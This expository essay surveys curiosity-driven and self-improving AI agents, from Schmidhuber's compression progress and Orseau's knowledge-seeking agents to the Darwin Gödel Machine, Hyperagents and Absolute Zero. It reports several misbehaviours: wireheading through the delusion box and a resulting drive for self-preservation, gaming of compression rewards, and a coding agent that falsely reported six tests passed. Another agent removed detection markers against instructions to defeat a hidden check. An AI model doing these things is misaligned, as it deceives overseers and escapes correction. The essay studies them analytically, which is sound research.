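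$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

Both terms use the same history, so the agent earns a reward only when its compressor improves, not merely because new data happen to be simple. Schmidhuber proposes that an object is more beautiful to an observer the more briefly that observer can describe it, and more interesting the faster the description is getting shorter. A song you have heard ten times in a row may still be beautiful but is no longer interesting. He extends the idea to science, art, music and jokes, mostly with anecdotes, and proposes psychological experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

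What counts as progress depends on the compressor. The digits of $\pi$ look random to a program that only counts how often digits follow one another, although a short program can generate all of them. Schmidhuber also gives a version that adds the logarithm of the running time to the description length, so saving one bit counts as much as halving the time needed to reproduce the data.

Compression progress is also awkward to use in training. Testing a compressor on a long history takes time, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The reward shrinks as the agent learns, and a good learning algorithm has to anticipate this.

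### The noisy television

A television showing random static traps an agent that is rewarded for its prediction errors. Suppose an agent watches a screen that is either black (0) or white (1) in each frame. One channel alternates between black and white, and the other sets each frame by a fair coin flip. The agent starts out undecided about which channel it is watching, predicts 0.5 for every frame, and needs 100 frames to find out. Its squared error is 0.25 per frame while it predicts 0.5. It stores each frame as 1 bit until it finds a pattern, and describing the alternating pattern takes 20 bits.

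| Total reward | Alternating, after 1,000 frames | Alternating, after 10,000 | Random, after 1,000 frames | Random, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 25 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Compression progress | 80 bits | 80 bits | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error does best by watching the random channel indefinitely. An agent rewarded for information gain has a reason to watch either channel until it knows which one it is, since finding out that a channel is noise also counts as learning something. If the reward is compression progress, the agent never earns anything from the noise. It also earns nothing in a completely dark room, because it can already describe everything it sees there.

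Schmidhuber pointed out the problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead of its error. In his system, another network learned to predict how much the predictor would change. This network could learn that noise had little lasting effect on the predictor, even though it kept producing large errors. A pattern too complicated for the predictor to learn causes the same problem, even without any randomness.

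In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tested the problem by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the picture. Agents rewarded for prediction errors took much longer to learn to reach the goal. Pathak's summaries offer little protection here, since the agent's own action changes the picture. Random network distillation should do better if the television has a limited set of channels, because its target depends only on the current picture and the second network eventually learns the target for each one. It can still register pictures that never repeat as new.

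### Agents that seek only knowledge

Curiosity usually serves some other goal. Schmidhuber combines it with an external reward, for instance by adding the two, and argues that engineers should build it in because external rewards are often rare. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent driven only by curiosity, which tries to explore its whole world as well as possible and needs no teacher.

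The agent considers every computable world, each represented by a program that turns the agent's actions into observations, and gives each program a prior probability. Let $\rho(h)$ be the total prior probability of the programs that are consistent with the history $h$. The agent's utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

which rises as the agent rules out more programs. If there are eight equally likely worlds and all of them agree about what happens when the agent presses a button, pressing it leaves $\rho$ at 1. If four of them predict that a box is empty and four that it is full, opening the box brings $\rho$ down to 0.5. The agent counts only the utility it will have a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can accept a dull stretch now to learn more later.

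Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning it eventually does as well at its goal as the best possible agent in its position. The proof covers only worlds without randomness. In a random world, every coin toss rules out the programs that would have produced the other result, so $\rho$ keeps falling while the agent learns nothing useful. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he conceded that the agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

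*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this problem by replacing Orseau's original utility with expected information gain. It proved that the resulting agent, KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is more than it needs to predict its own future. It avoids inescapable traps as well. A trap in which every observation is the same would make prediction perfect but leave nothing to learn. These results apply to an ideal agent that considers every computable world, which no real computer can do. The paper also reports toy experiments in which the agent behaved as expected.

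### False inputs

An intelligent agent may find it easier to change what its sensors report than to change the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs whatever program the agent gives it, so the agent can leave its observations unchanged or replace them.

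An agent that maximises reward programs the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It need not be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

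$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two thirds. An agent that seeks a particular goal uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success. An agent that seeks correct predictions uses it to show itself something easy to predict, and no longer sees the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the program and already knows what the program will show. It can still rule out hypotheses about the real world by observing it, which it could not do with its sensors covered. Orseau says more generally in the MIRI interview that an agent can fake rewards but cannot surprise itself with knowledge it already has.

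Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue only that an ideal version, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward maximiser comes to behave just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, since it can collect full reward from the box for as long as it survives. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, but survival alone does not achieve its goal, so it has to keep investigating. More than a decade before Elon Musk proposed building a curious AI, Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it does what its designers specified. That reason does not settle whether people should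 want it to do so.

Compression progress is easier to fake. Yudkowsky objects that an agent could build a device that encrypts a very regular string with a random key, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key. Suppose the string is a million zeros. Once encrypted, it looks like noise, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals a 256-bit key, the agent can describe the encrypted string with the key and a short decryption program, and earns a reward of nearly a million bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

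The agent could get very close to the highest possible reward in this way. If its compressor can always store data uncompressed, the agent can never save more bits than its sensors have delivered, and the device lets it save almost all of them. Scientific research would rarely do as well, because real observations contain noise and laws are hard to find. Schmidhuber's paper gives two reasons for an agent to become bored: data may seem likely to stay incompressible, or may take too much computation to compress. Neither applies to a device that always reveals its key, since decryption with the key takes little computation. Penalizing running time therefore doesn't help much either.

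An agent that seeks information about the laws of its world would lose interest sooner. Once it understands the device and knows that the keys are random, it learns nothing new about how the world works from another key. So the objection applies more to compression progress as a final goal than to curiosity in general. Compression progress may still work well as a training aid where the agent cannot build such a device.

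### Curiosity and the cat

Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may do harm and "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about that possibility. It concerns agents that receive rewards between 0 and 1 and explore in order to find out how to get more of them. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

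$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

$V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected discounted future reward under its policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve after the same history. This requirement is modest in that an agent that has fallen into an inescapable hole is optimal, because no policy could now do better.

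The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent ever closer to maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. This means the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the latter incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too, just as hospital patients whose pens are taken away for safety also lose their means of writing.

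The proof shows that the agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it has jumped off a wall ten times and decides never to jump again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but in which the eleventh jump leads to maximal reward forever. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it can't rule out the eleventh jump, or the twelfth. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

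A weaker requirement, that the agent be close to optimal on average over time, leads to nearly the same result. The event then regularly either happens or stops being accessible. The theorem covers several known agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces one of them, Inq, which explores more the more it expects to learn. For the existing agents of this kind, the result holds even if there is a heaven.

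The danger comes from the guarantee of optimality in every computable environment, and an agent can be curious without that guarantee. AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability and maximises expected reward, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give anything. An agent that discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9 should try the second button at the start, because one attempt raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and a further attempt isn't worth the lost reward. An agent that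 stops there may miss a lot of reward, but stopping is sensible given what it knows.

The theorem does not apply directly to KL-KSA, which has no external reward. KL-KSA avoids traps in order to keep learning, but this doesn't make its exploration safe, because an experiment that leaves the agent unharmed could still harm someone else.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely hands over control. In a simple simulated world with dangers, it did better than both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety depends entirely on the mentor avoiding the dangerous actions that the agent would otherwise have tried.

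### Curiosity in language models

Developers of language models use curiosity mainly to keep training from getting stuck. In a common method, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model receives a reward for the correct ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration comes mostly from randomness in choosing each word or part of a word. Models often end up repeating a few ways of reasoning, and a curiosity bonus rewards them for trying others.

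The method in *CDE* (2025) adds two bonuses to the reward for a correct answer. One depends on the perplexity of the model's response, which is higher when the model assigns the response's words lower probabilities. For example, a response has a perplexity of 4 if the model gives each word a probability of one quarter. The other depends on how much several estimates of the expected reward differ. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method raised scores by about three points compared with training on correctness alone.

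*Count Counts* (2025) also keeps the reward for correct answers but adds a bonus for lines of reasoning that the model has rarely produced. Since two long solutions are almost never identical, a small network estimates how often the model has produced something similar. The bonus improved results on difficult reasoning benchmarks and made the solutions more varied. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses no external check. It mainly rewards solutions whose intermediate steps point steadily towards their own final answer rather than other candidates, and it adds a curiosity reward for steps to which the model assigned a low probability. A penalty prevents a few extremely improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward, which would otherwise favour gibberish.

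Researchers dispute whether any of this counts as curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that such bonuses measure the model's output and not what the model has learned about the world. Schmidhuber is a co-author, so the paper partly defends his own definition, but the distinction is real. A model can earn a perplexity bonus for an unusual proof without making any prediction about the world that could turn out to be wrong. This may do no harm in mathematics, because the answer check filters out mistakes and the bonus only has to produce variety.

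The paper calls a system "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and keeps what it has learned after the text it was working from is no longer available. A system that also decides for itself what to investigate counts as open-ended. To test whether a system acts in order to learn, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering it several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. The preference should disappear when researchers switch off the intrinsic reward.

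They find a few systems that come closer to their definition. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, acts to test them and revises them based on the results. AutoDiscovery records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to decide what to investigate next. Here the reward depends on something outside the model, although people still choose the datasets.

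In WorldLLM, plain prediction error worked better as a reward than learning progress, which proved hard to estimate. Learning progress is the safer reward when the environment contains unpredictable noise, such as television static, but an agent can use it only if it can estimate how much it is learning.

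## What would it mean for a system to aim at improving itself?

A change to a system counts as an improvement only by some measure. For Omohundro's chess robot, a change is an improvement if it leads to better chess. A system whose final goal is self-improvement has no such task to measure changes against, so its designer has to define "better" in some other way.

### Speed and accuracy

The simplest measures of improvement are speed and error. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) counts a program as improved if it solves the same problems faster or with less memory, makes fewer errors, or gets closer to the best solution. He distinguishes this from mere self-modification, which changes the code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Ordinary self-improvement tunes a program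 against a fixed standard. For example, a genetic algorithm keeps the variants that score best on a given test. Recursive self-improvement also makes the system better at finding further improvements.

Self-improvement can quickly stop producing gains. A supercompiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can also be run on its own code. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might bring a 20% gain and the second 3%, with no gain left after a few more. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement either, although engineering a faster kind of memory would.

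Speed and error rates work as measures of improvement when every version of the program does the same job, but a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another. Suppose an update raises a system's score in chemistry from 60 to 70 and lowers its score in law from 80 to 75. The update is an improvement only if law counts less than twice as much as chemistry, and how much each should count can't be determined from the scores. Yampolskiy answers that we mainly want more intelligence, which IQ tests adapted for machines could approximate, but someone still has to choose the questions for those tests.

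He also points out that a recursively improving system might replace most of its code, which makes it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He therefore describes such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

### Provable gains: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design. "Useful" means that the rewrite raises a utility function $u$, which the designer supplies. A typical choice is the usual objective of reinforcement learning, the expected sum of rewards, counted over the rest of the machine's life. The machine works as follows:

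1. The designer loads it with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment as far as anyone knows it, the cost of each computation, and $u$.
2. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the proof searcher looks for a program that would change the machine's code, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile.
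3. The proof has to establish a "target theorem", which states that running this program now gives higher utility than keeping the present code and searching on.
4. Once it has such a proof, the machine runs the program, which can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, which includes every rewrite the machine might find later. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent. It covers only the choice between switching now and waiting, so the result may not be the best machine anyone could build.

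The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. If the machine could double the speed of part of its proof searcher, it might be easy to prove that this is worth the short time the change takes. Some improvements take longer. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building faster hardware. If it gets no reward during those 10 years and its reward is otherwise proportional to its speed, the new hardware has to be more than 11% faster to increase its total reward.

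Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, and a real machine would also miss those it can't prove in the time and memory available. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the program and its proof searcher as changing parts of one computation, which a fixed program could simulate with the same resources. Proving that a change increases utility therefore doesn't establish that the machine can now solve problems that were beyond those resources.

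A Gödel machine can replace its utility function $u$, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. It may also delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. It improves itself only as a means to higher utility, unless the designer writes a $u$ that measures capability.

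### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offer such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and take the range to be as wide as a computer can handle:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

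The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward agents that assume the simpler rule. They conclude that the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

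The score can't be computed exactly, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. A system that aimed to raise its own universal intelligence would have to use an approximation.

It would also depend on the rewards, which belong to the environments, and on how the environments are weighted, both of which come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they think its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Since $E$ contains both an environment that rewards an action and one that punishes it, the agent's score depends on which has more weight.

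The weights depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments. On one machine, the first takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 6. On another machine, these lengths are swapped. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second scores 0.114 on the first machine and 0.027 on the second. An agent with the opposite strengths scores 0.027 on the first machine and 0.114 on the second, so changing the machine reverses the agents' ranking.

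Switching machines changes every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, so they think the choice of machine hardly matters. But these bits appear in an exponent, and a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the universal machine used to weight possible worlds. AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own weighting, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum under a weighting based on another universal machine. For any computable policy, there is also a weighting that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, a policy of always pressing the left button would do very well if nearly all the weight fell on worlds that reward exactly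 that. The measure Hutter proposed in 2007 therefore can't rank agents until someone chooses a machine.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts this with prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. A predictor sees its mistakes and can correct them, whereas an agent that starts out convinced an action is disastrous may never try it and so never find out. Accepting only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine would still require choosing the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

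### Making the goal itself the thing to improve

In 2020 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered a goal with almost no content: improve this goal, in a way consistent with its spirit, and fulfil the improved version. He called it "somewhat vacuous" and preferred a version that also asks the system to achieve something, $A$, such as a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. In his notation, the system should fulfil

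$$G = \{\text{achieve } A;\ \text{create } G_1 \text{ so that } G_1 > G \text{ and } G \Rightarrow G_1;\ \text{fulfil } G_1\}.$$

$G_1 > G$ means that the new goal consists of the old one combined with something of non-zero complexity. $G \Rightarrow G_1$ means that the new goal fulfils the spirit of the old one, and $G$ itself has to specify how to interpret "spirit". A pointless addition would satisfy the first condition, so the second alone has to distinguish a better goal from a merely longer one.

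Fulfilling $G_1$ means creating $G_2$, and so on. Small errors could add up until the goal has nothing in common with the first. Goertzel asked when the series would instead approach a limit. That limit would have to be a goal that stays the same when something is added to it. Only an infinite object can do this. For example, putting another 1 in front of an endless list of 1s leaves the list unchanged. He sketched a way to measure the distance between such goals and found it plausible that the series approaches a limit.

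If a system's goals converge as it repeatedly revises itself, a very advanced system that has already been through many revisions may keep its goals roughly as they are. But Goertzel found no reason to expect the same of a system that starts with roughly human goals. If each revision moves the goal half as far as the one before, for example, the goal eventually settles, but half of the total movement comes with the first revision and about 94% within the first four. Goertzel called his conclusions highly tentative, and even a full proof of convergence would not show whether people would like the goal the system converges on.

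### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with tests because they think most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool that seems certain to help a programming agent may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change, so all improvement has to come from the surrounding code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then gives the new agent a coding test. The new agent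 enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, which come from real software projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The changes also helped when the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had played no part in the search. With it, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best one solved 59.5%.

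In this system, "better" means a higher score on a coding test. Zhang and colleagues assume that the score also reflects an agent's ability to improve itself, since changing its own code is a coding task. In a comparison where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which supports this assumption. The agents could not alter the test, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

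One agent gamed its score in a separate experiment. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a remedy. Their software marked every real tool call with special symbols, and a check hidden from the agents searched the model's own text for those symbols as a sign of imitated calls. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored the full 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the symbols, against its instructions, so the check could no longer detect imitated calls. Gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code.

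### Judging an agent by its descendants

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. An agent's own score can therefore be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead estimates an agent's promise from its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues proved that knowing the measure's true value would, under certain assumptions, be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

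In practice the system pools each agent's test results with those of its descendants. Suppose one agent has solved 5 problems out of 10 and its descendants 30 out of 100, while another has solved 4 out of 10 and its descendants 60 out of 100. The first agent has the better score of its own, but the pooled rates are 32% and 58%, so the system is more likely to build on the second.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep this way of choosing parents and change what an agent gets to see before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed it the record of one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different problems, which helps to separate a lasting weakness from bad luck, or another agent's attempt at the same problem. Liu and colleagues define the utility of an agent $a$ as its expected success on problems $\tau$ from a distribution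 $\mathcal{D}$:

$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[r(a,\tau)\right],$$

where $r$ is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise. This is an average over tasks, like universal intelligence, with the researchers' choice of benchmark in place of the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Both systems started from the same agent, had the same number of tests and modifications, and improved themselves on 60 Polyglot problems. Liu and colleagues then gave the resulting agents problems from two other benchmarks.

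| Problems solved | First agent | Huxley–Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The Huxley–Gödel agent gained 27 points on Polyglot, the test that guided its development, and lost 3 on SWE-bench Pro. The loss may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues used only part of SWE-bench Pro and could do few repeated runs. But the agent had clearly become better at Polyglot without becoming much better at programming in general. The Mendel Gödel agent improved on all three benchmarks.

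### Getting better at improving

An agent can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. Learning to write better poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure, which people designed for coding, to determine what each agent works on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the program that the agent can edit. Each hyperagent contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself.

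Zhang and colleagues directly measure how well a meta agent improves task agents. They keep the meta agent unchanged, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and record how much better the best one is than the task agent it started with. On grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, the original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0. Meta agents that had developed while working on paper reviews and robot training achieved 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, starting from the same task agent. They had acquired methods useful for any task, such as recording which changes had helped and keeping notes for later versions.

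In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. Hyperagents do get better at improving themselves, at least over a limited number of rounds. The advantage of earlier experience shrank when the systems could keep modifying their meta agents for 200 rounds. Systems with that experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* says that the results don't establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

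Even here, people decide what counts as better in each field. They score paper reviews by agreement with the decisions conferences made, whether or not those decisions were good, and mathematics by agreement with expert graders. The underlying models, the tasks and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents the problems it trains on and then solves them. Unlike the coding agents, this system changes the model's own weights. In some problems, the model gets a short program and has to predict its output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. In others, it has to write a short program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers.

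The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{r}$, the solver's average success over several attempts at the problem:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1,\\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for problems that the solver always or never gets right, since it can learn little from them. It is highest for problems that are only just solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved four times gets 0.5.

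Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and used no human-written problems. The model had, however, already learned from human text and code. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved its average from 23.9 to 39.1 on standard mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. Larger models gained more. A Llama model trained the same way occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying and called an "uh-oh moment".

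The model chooses its own problems, but running the code in Python determines which answers are right, and people chose the kinds of problem and the formula for difficulty. The formula is only a proxy for learning, and it has a weakness similar to the one prediction error has with a noisy television. Zhao and colleagues exclude programs that behave randomly, but a program could still scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess the single digit the program returns. If one guess in ten is right, the proposer receives a reward of 0.9 for a problem that teaches the solver nothing.

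## Can a goal defined by capability tell a system what to do?

Today's self-improving agents rely on people to define "better", through coding benchmarks, expert grades or programs that check answers. Suppose a designer provides no such measure, and the system's only goal is to become more able, where "more able" just means better placed to become more able still. That goal gives the system no reason to do one thing rather than another.

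### Value that comes only from later value

Write $V(s)$ for the value of a state $s$, and $s'$ for the states the system could move to next. If a state is worth only what it leads to, and each step of delay shrinks that worth by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then

$$V(s) = \gamma \max_{s'} V(s').$$

Setting every value to zero is the only bounded solution to this equation. Let $M$ be the smallest upper bound on the size of the values. Each value is $\gamma$ times some other value, so none can exceed $\gamma M$ in size. This means $M$ is at most $\gamma M$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $M$ must be zero. All actions therefore have the same value.

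The same thing happens step by step in a corridor of five cells. If the robot starts by guessing that every cell is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, recalculating gives 9, then 8.1, and after 50 rounds about 0.05. Starting with different guesses for different cells only delays the decline toward zero.

If the values have no limit, the equation has other solutions. One is an endless staircase on which each step is worth 11% more than the one below. Every step then gets its value from the next one, as in a speculative bubble where people buy only because they expect a higher price tomorrow. This solution requires infinitely many states, and nothing in the equation makes it preferable to the solution where every value is zero.

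If later value counts in full ($\gamma = 1$), any constant solves the equation, so every state could be worth 7, or a million. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares two calculators. One works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will itself display when somebody presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. He used the comparison to explain why "right" must refer to a fixed question rather than to whatever someone ends up wanting. A system that aims at "better" and lets each new version decide what better means is like the second calculator.

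To rank anything, the equation needs a base term $r(s)$, a value that a state has regardless of what follows:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s').$$

If $r$ is 1 in the leftmost cell and 0 elsewhere, the five cells are worth 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, and the robot heads left from wherever it is. If $r$ is 1 in the rightmost cell instead, it heads right. The LessWrong reference page *Terminal vs Instrumental* similarly defines terminal preferences as those derived "locally" rather than from distant consequences, and the base term is the local part of this calculation.

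The maximum occupancy principle has this recursive form too, with the entropy of actions and of their results as its base term. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that their equation has exactly one solution and that repeated recalculation converges on it. If both entropy weights were zero, the base term would disappear, leaving only the empty equation.

### Mijic's universal instrumental values

In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic proposed a base term that would not depend on anyone's tastes. He suggested that people adopt as final goals whatever a large majority of possible agents would want instrumentally. His "universal instrumental values" closely resemble Omohundro's drives and the convergent goals that Bostrom listed four years later. Mijic wanted to formalise transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and he thought his list more objective than a traditional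 catalogue of human goods such as health, happiness and knowledge. He did not recommend it for AI because, he said, writing any brand-new philosophical idea into the first self-improving system would be "far too dangerous".

An early critic, named only as Carl, imagined one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Both seek power, but each wants it for its own side and would like the other to have less. Mijic answered that he meant each agent in isolation. On that reading the agents don't share a goal, because each wants power for itself, like two people who both want to own the same house.

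Yudkowsky replied in August 2008 with *Invisible Frameworks*, an essay posted on Overcoming Bias and later moved to LessWrong. He first pointed out that no action appeals to every possible mind. For example, some possible mind wants only to avoid pressing a certain green button. Under some weighting of possible minds, most might still press certain buttons, such as one that dispenses free energy. But someone would have to choose that weighting, just as someone has to choose the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

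Yudkowsky's main objection to Mijic's rule, which turns widely useful means into final goals, was that an agent following it keeps losing its purpose. Driving is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and even manufacturing more cars. Since nearly every intelligent agent needs to travel, the rule should make travel a final goal, and its followers would drive around with no destination. Mijic had listed creativity but not driving, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that Mijic was picking items that appeal to humans rather than applying a fixed procedure. One reader added that Mijic had also left out destroying all agents with different aims, which would serve most aims too. Another replied that this rarely happens in nature because it takes so many resources.

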